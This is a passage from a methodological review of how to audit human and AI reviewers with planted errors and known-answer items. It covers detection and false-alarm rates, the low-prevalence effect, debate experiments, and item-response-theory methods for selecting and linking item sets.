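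With one run per version, three catches out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The second request combined an authority's opinion with a prompt to look again, so either could explain the improvement. Some versions changed more than one detail, and the excess product could have had an innocent explanation, such as leftover solvent. The demonstration is better evidence that the method is workable than it is of ChatGPT's ability to check chemistry.

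*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea on a larger scale, with 19 compliance tasks built from restaurant reviews. In each task, an assistant recommended either a restaurant that met all of a user's criteria or one that broke exactly one of them. Whenever a recommendation broke a criterion, a visible review revealed the violation. Five AI overseers accepted or rejected the recommendations, giving 4,551 usable judgements. The study also varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described.

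The overseers caught at least 99% of the planted errors however much checking the assistant claimed to have done, and in 98% of these catches they named the criterion that the restaurant had broken. But when the reviews had no labels, they also rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without an account of the checking and 60% of those with a detailed one. The worst overseer, Qwen3-Next, had a false-alarm rate of 58% with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Labelling the reviews reduced its false-alarm rates to 25% and 65%. The two Claude Opus models changed much less.

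The study provides little insight into errors that are hard to find, because the evidence was always on screen. The flawed items were so easy that they barely measured differences in detection between overseers, and nearly all the useful information came from the sound items.

Asking for reasons helps to separate real detections from lucky guesses. In Mahmud's audit of 1,309 correct detections, 94% identified the actual defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained the bug in only 41%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when Mahmud told it to trace the code step by step and give its reasons before its verdict. Because instructions can affect accuracy, an auditor should use the same ones for calibration items as for ordinary work.

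### Questions with withheld answers

Researchers studying scalable oversight use known answers to test whether an AI system can help people judge claims outside their expertise. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In earlier tests, an AI model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

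Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they questioned the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong beforehand. In 20 of those cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. The researchers knew the correct answers but could not be sure the model would repeat its mistakes. An auditor who wants to test how people respond to a wrong AI answer should show them a recorded one.

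In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between such statements. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI system arguing for an assigned answer did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped only some AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

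The share of wrong advice strongly affects how competent a reviewer appears in these experiments. A reviewer who always agreed with the AI would score 75% in Recchia and colleagues' study, but only 50% with Carro and colleagues' single adviser, who argued for each answer equally often.

Earlier debate experiments made questions hard by hiding a text from the judge while the AI debaters could read it. Carro and colleagues recount that debate worked better than a single adviser in that set-up, but without the hidden text it didn't consistently work better than having judges answer the questions directly. Debate's success with hidden information may therefore not carry over to an overseer who can see everything but lacks the expertise to understand it.

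### Whether planted errors are too easy

The main objection to planted errors is that they could be easier than real ones, less varied, or recognisable as planted.

Mahmud's study has the fairest comparison of difficulty because it used the same 42 designs for both kinds of error. The 12 models missed real bugs, which AI code generators had made, in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%), and missed bugs created by changing a single operator in 9 of 504 (1.8%). An auditor relying on the artificial bugs would therefore underestimate the miss rate for real bugs by a factor of about three. False alarm rates were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%. Because all 12 models reviewed the same 42 designs, the 504 reviews of each kind are weaker evidence than 504 independent reviews would be.

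Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, reported a far larger gap for software. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of bugs it reported with the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.847 on 100 injected bugs and 0.066 on 50 real bug fixes. The injected bugs appeared in changes with a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real fixes. The answer key for the real fixes also treated every altered passage as a bug, although some alterations only tidied the code. On another benchmark of 50 real code changes, with a key written by people, the same model scored 0.364. Much of the gap may therefore come from the longer changes and the poor key.

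Teo and colleagues found a similar drop in reviews of scientific papers. They used AI to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers. The best review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claim, but only 26% of the errors in withdrawn papers, even with lenient scoring. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers, so the mismatch in subject may explain part of the difference.

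Some planted errors are easy to catch because the correct version still appears elsewhere in the paper. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report 2.25. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two numbers, without understanding the research. A real mistake often carries through the rest of the work and leaves no such contradiction.

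But planted errors can be hard to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one inserted error each, and the best reviewer caught only 27% of the errors. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that AI models mastered it immediately. Making the errors harder required deleting passages from the papers as well as inserting mistakes.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used an AI critic to test whether planted bugs were hard to find. Contractors added bugs to code written by ChatGPT, explained each one, and were asked to check that the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained mostly on such examples, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

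These inserted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones from ChatGPT's training data, and more severe on average. But the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, so it left out the hardest ones. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. CriticGPT had learned to overlook some kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

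An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors with difficult programming-contest problems. They had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions written by ChatGPT, one that passed the tests and one that failed. This made the errors natural while keeping the correct answer certain. Auditors of AI-written code can copy this design if the tests are good.

There is fairly strong evidence that planted errors are less varied than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 faulty programs written by AI for human work, but the AI's bugs were less diverse than real students' errors. Two types, mistakes in conditions and mistakes at boundaries, made up 68% of the AI's bugs, while 28% of the students' errors went into a catch-all category.

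Respondents may recognise an error as planted if it was made carelessly. In Teo and colleagues' check of 50 contradictions, raters thought 34% disrupted the flow of the text and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. McAleese and colleagues trained models to distinguish altered from untouched code and found that small models did poorly, though larger ones did better. An auditor can reduce the problem by making harmless edits to the sound items too, so that signs of editing don't reveal which items are flawed.

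The detection rate is probably too high when a simple rule produces the errors, and it could be too high or too low when skilled people write the errors deliberately and test them against a strong critic. The safest course is to include some natural errors that experts have confirmed and report their detection rate separately. Even these will underrepresent the errors that nobody has noticed.

### Human reviewers and rare flaws

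People tend to miss more flaws when flaws are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Real screening often involves even rarer targets. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

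*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) tested experts during their normal work. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. The miss rate for the same cancers had been much higher during normal work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts radiologists' miss rate at up to 30%, citing this study.

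The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Planted cases can reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When 50 displays were added that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, students found a larger share of the Ts in the original 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The added displays raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%, and later experiments suggested that this increase mattered more than the feedback.

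The benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When students looked for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter the added displays contained more often. So if an auditor keeps planting the same kind of flaw, reviewers may get better at finding that kind but no better at finding others. The audit results would then overstate how much their real work had improved.

Results from other insertion methods are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

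Airports routinely test baggage screeners with known cases. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate and let them return to work only after they pass a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport.

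They also had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the number of missed images in the sample, they found that 34% had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it put the threat in a bag. Choosing better places for planted items could therefore make them much harder to recognise as fake.

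The 88% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many real weapons screeners would find, because some images are recognisable and inserting them makes threats more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of test, but the higher miss rate is a reason not to rely on projected images alone.

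### How many items should be flawed

An auditor who wants to know how people perform in ordinary work should keep flaws about as rare as they usually are. Suppose 1% of outputs are flawed and the auditor wants to plant 100 more flawed ones. Adding them to 2,000 outputs would raise the share of flawed work to 5.7%, while adding them to 20,000 would raise it to only 1.5%. But one person couldn't review 20,000 outputs in a reasonable time, so the auditor may be able to measure only a team's detection rate, not each person's.

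A separate test in which half the items are flawed is much quicker and gives a more precise estimate of missed flaws. Reviewers in such a test expect flaws, so the auditor should treat the result as a likely upper limit on how well they detect them in ordinary work. If the aim is to improve detection rather than measure it, planting flaws frequently may help, provided they are as varied as the real ones.

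The number of flaws in a long item also matters, because a reviewer who finds several may start looking for more. Litvak put ten errors in each paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) instead spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper and included a clean copy to measure false alarms.

When an AI judge gets each item in a fresh conversation, the share of flawed items can't affect its verdicts, so the auditor can choose the split between flawed and unflawed items for statistical precision. This doesn't apply if the instructions mention how often to expect flaws, or if the judge retains information from earlier items.

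A single accuracy figure depends on the proportion of flawed items. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of buggy modules and rejected 58.8% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 98% if every module were buggy, 70% if half were, and 47% if one in ten were. The proportion also affects whether overseers should be shown a detailed account of the assistant's checking. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the account is worth showing only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one item in ten were flawed, the same error rates would raise that threshold to about 135 times.

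## Experiments on selecting items and linking one set to the next

Suppose an auditor has a bank of 500 known-answer items and uses 50 in each audit. The auditor has to choose 50 for this month and a different 50 later, and then needs a way to compare the two results.

Most experiments on choosing items come from researchers who want benchmarks that are cheaper to run. They use some models' answers to choose a small subset of a benchmark, give that subset to other models, and check how well the results match those models' scores or ranking on the full benchmark. A close match shows that the subset can replace the full benchmark, but not that the benchmark is sound, because a representative subset of a benchmark with wrong answer keys will reproduce the wrong scores.

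### Random draws

The simplest method is to draw k of the bank's N items at random and report the share the respondent gets right. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared this with more elaborate methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random tenth of the items were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. TinyBenchmarks, which chooses items using item response theory, was off by 3.3 points. Anchor Points, which takes one item from each group of items that models answer alike, was off by 6.8.

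Random draws do occasionally go badly wrong. If a draw happens to contain too many easy items, every model's score rises together. Ling and colleagues derive the standard deviation of this common shift:

s = σ × √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across the items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. If 100 items are drawn from a bank of 1,000, and models are right about 80% of the time (σ = 0.4) with ρ = 0.3, the shift has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, whether there are 50 models or 5,000. Like the uncertainty from wrong keys, the shift largely cancels out only when two judges answer the same items.

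Their remedy, BestRand, selects the most representative of many random draws. The auditor gives a large random pool of items to a few cheap "probe" models and records their average scores. A computer then draws many sets of k items from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' average scores are closest to those on the whole pool. With a tenth of the items, this reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 3.2 points to 2.7. BestRand needs no item parameters, so an auditor with only a handful of models can use it.

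### The most informative items

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, compared two ways of selecting items while developing a way to add new benchmarks to an existing suite. One took the k items with the highest estimated discrimination, which favours informative items because item information grows with the square of discrimination. The other took k items spread over the whole range of difficulty and discrimination. The first set predicted models' full scores with substantially larger errors than the second.

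Discrimination estimates are also least reliable for the items with the highest estimates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this with its 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. It split the models into two random halves, estimated discrimination separately in each, and picked the 25 items with the highest values in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

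Some items top such a list because they really separate strong models from weak ones, and others because of luck. The two-parameter model exaggerates the discrimination of the lucky ones. If every model above a certain ability happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination rises, so the estimate grows without limit. The researchers regularised the fit by adding priors that make extreme values less likely. The top 25 items then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. An auditor with 20 or 30 respondents, far fewer than in either half of this study, needs such priors even more.

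Using the regularised estimates, the researchers built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each ability they had found in the eight benchmarks. They checked the tests on models that had not been used to choose the items. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.94 for strictness in refusing requests, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for handling harm that depends on context. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so choosing the items helped a lot with truthfulness but hardly at all with contextual harm.

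Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, describe a more careful way to build a fixed set. Starting with no items, they repeatedly add the one that most reduces

Σm 1 / √(Σj Ij(θm))

The inner sum runs over the items in the set and the outer sum over the reference models, so each term of the outer sum is the standard error of one model's ability estimate. Once the set measures strong models well, another item aimed at them reduces the total only slightly, so the search then picks items that suit weaker models. In one variant, the search takes items from each quarter of the difficulty range in turn. Spagliardi and colleagues report that fixed sets used 80% to 99.8% fewer items than the full versions of six safety benchmarks. However, each check ranked only ten held-out models, which is much easier than measuring any one of them precisely.

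### Clusters and difficulty strata

Clustering aims for a small set that resembles the whole bank. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fit an item response model to the reference respondents' answers, and describe each item by its estimated parameters.
2. Sort the items into k groups with similar parameters, using an algorithm such as K-means.
3. Keep the item closest to the centre of each group.
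4. Weight each kept item by its group's share of the bank, or use the fitted model to predict the respondent's results on the other items.

A simpler, related method uses only difficulty. The auditor sorts the items from easiest to hardest, cuts the list into k equal strata and takes the middle item from each.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared these methods on an AI agent that answers questions about a company's data. The study had 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark, collected over 52 days. It used the first 287 runs to choose questions and the last 287 to test the choice. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. For the fixed sets, the estimates combine the weighted average with the fitted model's predictions. The last row is a simple adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far.

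| Method | 50 questions | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Difficulty strata | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Clusters by item parameters | 5.47 | 2.88 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| Clusters by past answers | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.27 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

Clusters based on item parameters did worse than random draws at three of these four sizes. That seems to conflict with Habba and colleagues' result, but they compared clusters against the most discriminating items, which are a weaker baseline than they sound. She and Lin also suggest that 287 runs of one agent contain too few distinct patterns of answers to estimate several parameters per question well. Strata need only a rough order of difficulty. When She and Lin built the strata from a single day's 14 runs instead of four weeks' data, the error with 200 questions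 rose only from 1.40 to 1.41 points.

She and Lin used the difficulty strata, even though a more complex adaptive test was more accurate. With the strata, every run has the same questions, so the developers can see which ones a new version fails, and the questions can run in parallel. Both advantages also matter to an auditor.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item in the light of the respondent's earlier answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give a typical procedure:

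1. Set the ability estimate to 0 and give the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.
2. Update the estimate after the answer.
3. Calculate how much information each unused item would provide at the new estimate.
4. Pick one of the five most informative items at random and give it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the standard error falls below a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

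The random choice in step 4 spreads use across the item bank, and on average two models' tests shared between 11% and 23% of their items. But every test starts with the same item, so an auditor who wants to protect the bank should randomise the first item too.

On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 commonsense items after filtering, Li and colleagues' adaptive test needed 41 items on average to estimate ability with a mean error of 0.16 units. A test of 100 random items had an error of 0.24. The gain was smaller when they converted abilities back into the share of right answers, with the adaptive test off by 2.0 points and the random test by 2.4. They had estimated the item parameters from more than 3,000 models, and an auditor of a few AI judges can't get that much data.

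Fluid Benchmarking is the best-known adaptive method for AI models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated item parameters from 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. They always gave the most informative item next. To find out which part of the method helped, they also chose items at random and scored models by estimated ability instead of the share of right answers.

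Ability scoring and adaptive item choice each helped. One test measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same skill. With ten items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places for random items with ordinary scoring, 14.1 for random items with ability scoring and 10.1 for the full adaptive method. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive choice barely improved the prediction. It still made results steadier from one stage of training to the next. With 500 items, the paper's measure of fluctuation was 4.9 for the adaptive method, compared with 10.2 for random items with ordinary scoring and 10.9 for random items with ability scoring.

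Fluid Benchmarking also avoided items with known label errors. In sets of 100 items from MMLU, it picked an average of 0.01 mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Items with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely picks them if the parameter estimates are good.

These conditions favoured adaptive testing, because a model can do almost nothing early in training and a great deal by the end, and a fixed set of items can't suit both stages. An auditor comparing competent annotators, or two versions of one judge, has a much narrower range of ability to cover and less to gain from adaptive testing.

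*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten adaptively chosen items predicted full scores on three of its eight safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.92 to 0.94, for 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random choice was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing did better on a combined score for all eight, where random choice needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones. Beyond 100 items there was no clear difference.

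A poor item model can make adaptive selection worse than random selection. In She and Lin's study, the adaptive test that assumed a single ability had larger errors than random draws at every size up to 75 questions. A version that allowed several abilities had smaller errors than random draws at every size. At 100 questions, its error was 1.97 points, compared with 2.94 for random draws. This version could select questions that tested skills not yet covered.

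### Objections to elaborate selection

In 2024 Madaan and colleagues criticised methods based on item response theory for making results fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for fixed sets of items. With 100 items, their measure of fluctuation was 30.5 for TinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for random items and 6.1 for the adaptive method. They conclude that the problem is caused by giving every model the same items, not by item response theory.

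Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, pick items whose results are closely related to models' total scores but not to results on items already picked. They then fit a regression that predicts the total from those items, without using an item response model. With 30 or 50 reference models and right-or-wrong items, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than the fixed sets from item response theory. With very few reference models, a broad set chosen by clustering gave smaller errors.

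Neither this study nor the main comparison by Ling and colleagues included an adaptive test, so they are evidence against elaborate fixed sets, not against Fluid Benchmarking. The stronger evidence against adaptive testing is that its advantage over choosing items at random often disappears at 50 to 100 items, a normal size for an audit.

Adaptive tests have practical drawbacks too. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, they take longer because items must be given one after another, and they give models different sets of items, which makes direct comparison harder. The raw score is also useless as a measure of accuracy. An adaptive test selects items that the respondent has about an even chance of getting right, so an excellent judge and a poor one may both score close to 50%. To report an error rate, the auditor has to use the item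 model to predict results on the rest of the bank.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, found a way around this last problem. Their method also learns which items are informative, but it draws items by lot, giving the informative ones a higher chance. Each draw yields one estimate of the respondent's accuracy over the whole bank:

estimate = average predicted success over the bank + (result − predicted success) / (N × q)

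The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the probability of drawing that item. Suppose the bank has 1,000 items, the average prediction is 80%, and the method draws an item with q = 0.002 and a predicted success of 50%. A right answer gives an estimate of 1.05 and a wrong one gives 0.55. Single estimates vary widely, but their average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions only narrow the confidence interval. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many items as uniform random sampling for an equally narrow interval. For an auditor who must report an error rate, this is a better use of item data than the standard adaptive test.

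If the purpose is only to rank respondents, the auditor can stop testing once the order is clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a method that uses most of its items to separate closely matched respondents and stops when it reaches the required confidence in their order. With 2% of the full testing budget, its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the true rankings, 0.13 higher than with randomly chosen items.

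### Putting two sets on one scale

When an auditor fits an item response model to two item sets separately, each fit sets its own zero and its own unit. If the model is right, the two scales differ only by a stretch A and a shift B:

θold = A × θnew + B

bold = A × bnew + B

aold = anew / A

These changes leave a(θ − b) the same, so the predicted chance of success doesn't change. The auditor can work out A and B from the anchor items.

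The mean-sigma method uses only the anchors' difficulties. It picks the A and B that give the new difficulties the same mean and standard deviation as the old ones:

A = SD(bold) / SD(bnew)

B = mean(bold) − A × mean(bnew)

Suppose four anchors had difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 last year and are estimated at −1.4, −0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 this year. Then A is 1.25 and B is 0.75, so a judge with an ability of 0.6 on this year's scale is at 1.5 on last year's. If estimation error had put the hardest anchor at 2.0 instead of 1.0, A would be 0.89, B would be 0.46, and the same judge would be at 1.0, half a unit lower.

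Characteristic-curve methods are less sensitive to such errors because they compare the items' whole curves. The version by Stocking and Lord adds up the anchors' curves to get the expected score on the anchor set at each ability. It then chooses A and B to minimise

Σθ [Σj Pj(θ; aold, bold) − Σj Pj(θ; anew/A, A × bnew + B)]²

The outer sum runs over a grid of abilities, and the inner sums run over the anchors. Haebara's version squares each item's difference before summing, so a curve that is too high can't cancel one that is too low. An item's discrimination and difficulty may both be somewhat wrong while its curve is nearly right for most respondents. In that case curve methods introduce little error, while the mean-sigma method passes on the whole error in difficulty.

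Sets of items can also be linked through respondents who answer both. Li and colleagues divided each large benchmark into parts of at least 100 items and fitted each part separately. Because every model had answered every item, they could align the parts with the mean-sigma method without any anchor items. An auditor who still has access to last year's AI judge can link the two years' items in a similar way by giving that judge this year's items, provided the judge has not changed.

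### Fixed parameter calibration

The third approach avoids having two scales. In fixed parameter calibration, the auditor keeps the anchors' old parameters, uses them to estimate the respondents' abilities, and fits only the new items. Habba and colleagues applied this to AI benchmarks with a model that allows several abilities:

P = exp(a·θ + d) / (1 + exp(a·θ + d))

Here θ and a are lists with one number per ability, a·θ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and d sets how easy the item is. The procedure starts with one benchmark, fits the model to the reference models' answers and chooses anchors by clustering. When a new benchmark arrives, the procedure fits its items with all earlier anchors held fixed, then chooses anchors from it as well. To evaluate a new model, the procedure gives it only the anchors, estimates θ and predicts its scores on the full suite.

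They tested this on 395 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the benchmarks or subjects one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as datasets were added. Re-estimating all the parameters at every step was no more accurate and took more computation each time. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and full results for different numbers of anchors per dataset.

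| Method | Leaderboard, 25 | Leaderboard, 100 | Leaderboard, 200 | MMLU, 10 | MMLU, 25 | MMLU, 50 | MMLU, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| All parameters re-estimated | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Here too, the advantage over random items shrinks as the sets grow. It is only 0.01 with 200 anchors on the leaderboard, and random items do slightly better on MMLU with 25 or 50. The comparison may also favor the fixed-parameter method, because it uses a model's answers to the anchors from every earlier dataset, while the random method uses only answers from the newest one. The high figures for 100 items on MMLU mean little, since some subjects, such as abstract algebra, have only 100 questions.

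The method also needs many reference models. On the leaderboard suite, the errors were unstable with 25 models and became reliable only at about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by reordering existing benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when anchors leak or drift between audits.

For an auditor, the main benefit of fixed parameters is that old results stay valid and comparable on the same scale, so nobody has to retest retired judges.

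### How to choose the anchors

The standard advice on anchors comes from exams for people. Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* recommends that anchors make up at least 20% of a test of 40 or more items, although 30 anchors may be enough for a very long test. The anchor set should have the same mix of content as the whole test and a similar spread of difficulty. Each anchor should keep the same wording and roughly the same position. Sinharay and Holland questioned the need for a similar spread of difficulty in 2007, after finding that anchors of mostly medium difficulty worked about as well.

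By the 20% rule, an audit of 50 items needs ten anchors. The rule assumes the hundreds or thousands of test takers that exams usually have. With 30 respondents, the standard error of one item's difficulty is at best 0.37, as calculated earlier. If only the shift B is unknown and the old difficulties are exact, the standard error of B is 0.37/√n for n anchors. That is 0.17 with five anchors, 0.08 with 20 and 0.05 with 50. An auditor with few respondents therefore needs more anchors than the 20% rule gives, and may do best to reuse at least half the set.

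The rule on content matters at least as much for AI models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that how strictly models refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful they were. With 25 items that all tested truthfulness, the rank correlation with full results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, was 0.73. It fell to 0.60 when the 25 items were spread over all eight benchmarks. An auditor whose anchors all test arithmetic can't tell whether this year's legal items are harder than last year's.

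### Whether item parameters carry over from people to models

Every linking method assumes that an anchor is equally difficult for respondents of equal ability in both groups. An anchor that violates this assumption shows differential item functioning (DIF). For example, a long legal document may be tiring for an annotator but easy for an AI judge of the same overall ability. If it serves as an anchor, the link between the two will be wrong. Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study, described earlier, found DIF between people and models in a third of the combinations of model and question.

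Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared people and models on 14 questions about digital skills. They fitted a Rasch model to answers from 6,245 South Korean adults, then had an AI model answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. Using the item difficulties estimated from the human answers, the AI's answers to 12 of the 14 items were more predictable than the Rasch model allows. When they estimated the difficulties from the AI's answers instead, scanning for malware was 5.6 units harder than the average item for computers and 8.7 units harder for mobile devices. These gaps are three to four times the whole range of the human difficulties. Yet the AI's answers had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of about 0.94, which would normally reassure a test developer.

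The study is only indirect evidence about calibration items, because its questions were about what someone can do and had no right answers, and because the AI was playing a role. But together with the hate speech results, it is a good reason not to use difficulties estimated from human annotators to choose or link items for AI judges. The auditor can keep the same items and answer keys for both groups and estimate the difficulties separately.

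### Whether they carry over between model families

Item parameters carry over better from one AI model to another. Li and colleagues estimated the parameters for ARC, a science benchmark, without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family. The scores they then reconstructed for those models were off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a random selection of models. She and Lin applied their difficulty strata unchanged to 299 runs of agents from five other families. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, almost the same as for the original agent and lower than the 1.86 for random questions. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted a Rasch model to 183 models' answers on 22 datasets and found that it predicted held-out answers nearly as well as those it was fitted to.

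Errors of a few points are too large to settle close comparisons, though. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF among five model families, including Llama and Qwen. Their model for the log odds of a right answer is

log(P / (1 − P)) = ηim + bi + δif

Here η is what the model's abilities predict for item i, b is how easy the item is, and δ is the extra advantage or disadvantage that family f has on that item. An item's DIF is the difference between its largest and smallest δ. With a DIF of 1, a model from the favoured family may have a 62% chance of success while an equally able model from another family has a 38% chance.

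Zheng and Yang then kept the half of the items with the least DIF, while preserving the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. They chose these items using one group of models and scored a separate group on them. The overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the items were a random half with the same mix. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third of the pairs swapped places with both the low-DIF and the random halves.

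No family gained consistently from the change, so this is not evidence that benchmarks favour a particular developer. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often than with random halves, so family differences explain only part of the effect. An auditor who finds a new judge one point better than the old one should score both on several halves of the anchor set. If the order keeps changing, the auditor has not established which judge is better.

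Very strong respondents are harder to measure. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no reference model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon reaches these items when given to a stronger model, and then can't rank them by difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that their regression underestimated the best models, and they advise against using a set chosen with one group of models to test much stronger or weaker ones. The auditor of a new AI judge often faces this problem, and has to re-estimate the difficulty of the hardest items once there are enough strong models to answer them.

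## Records of exposure and leakage in exams, annotation work and AI benchmarks

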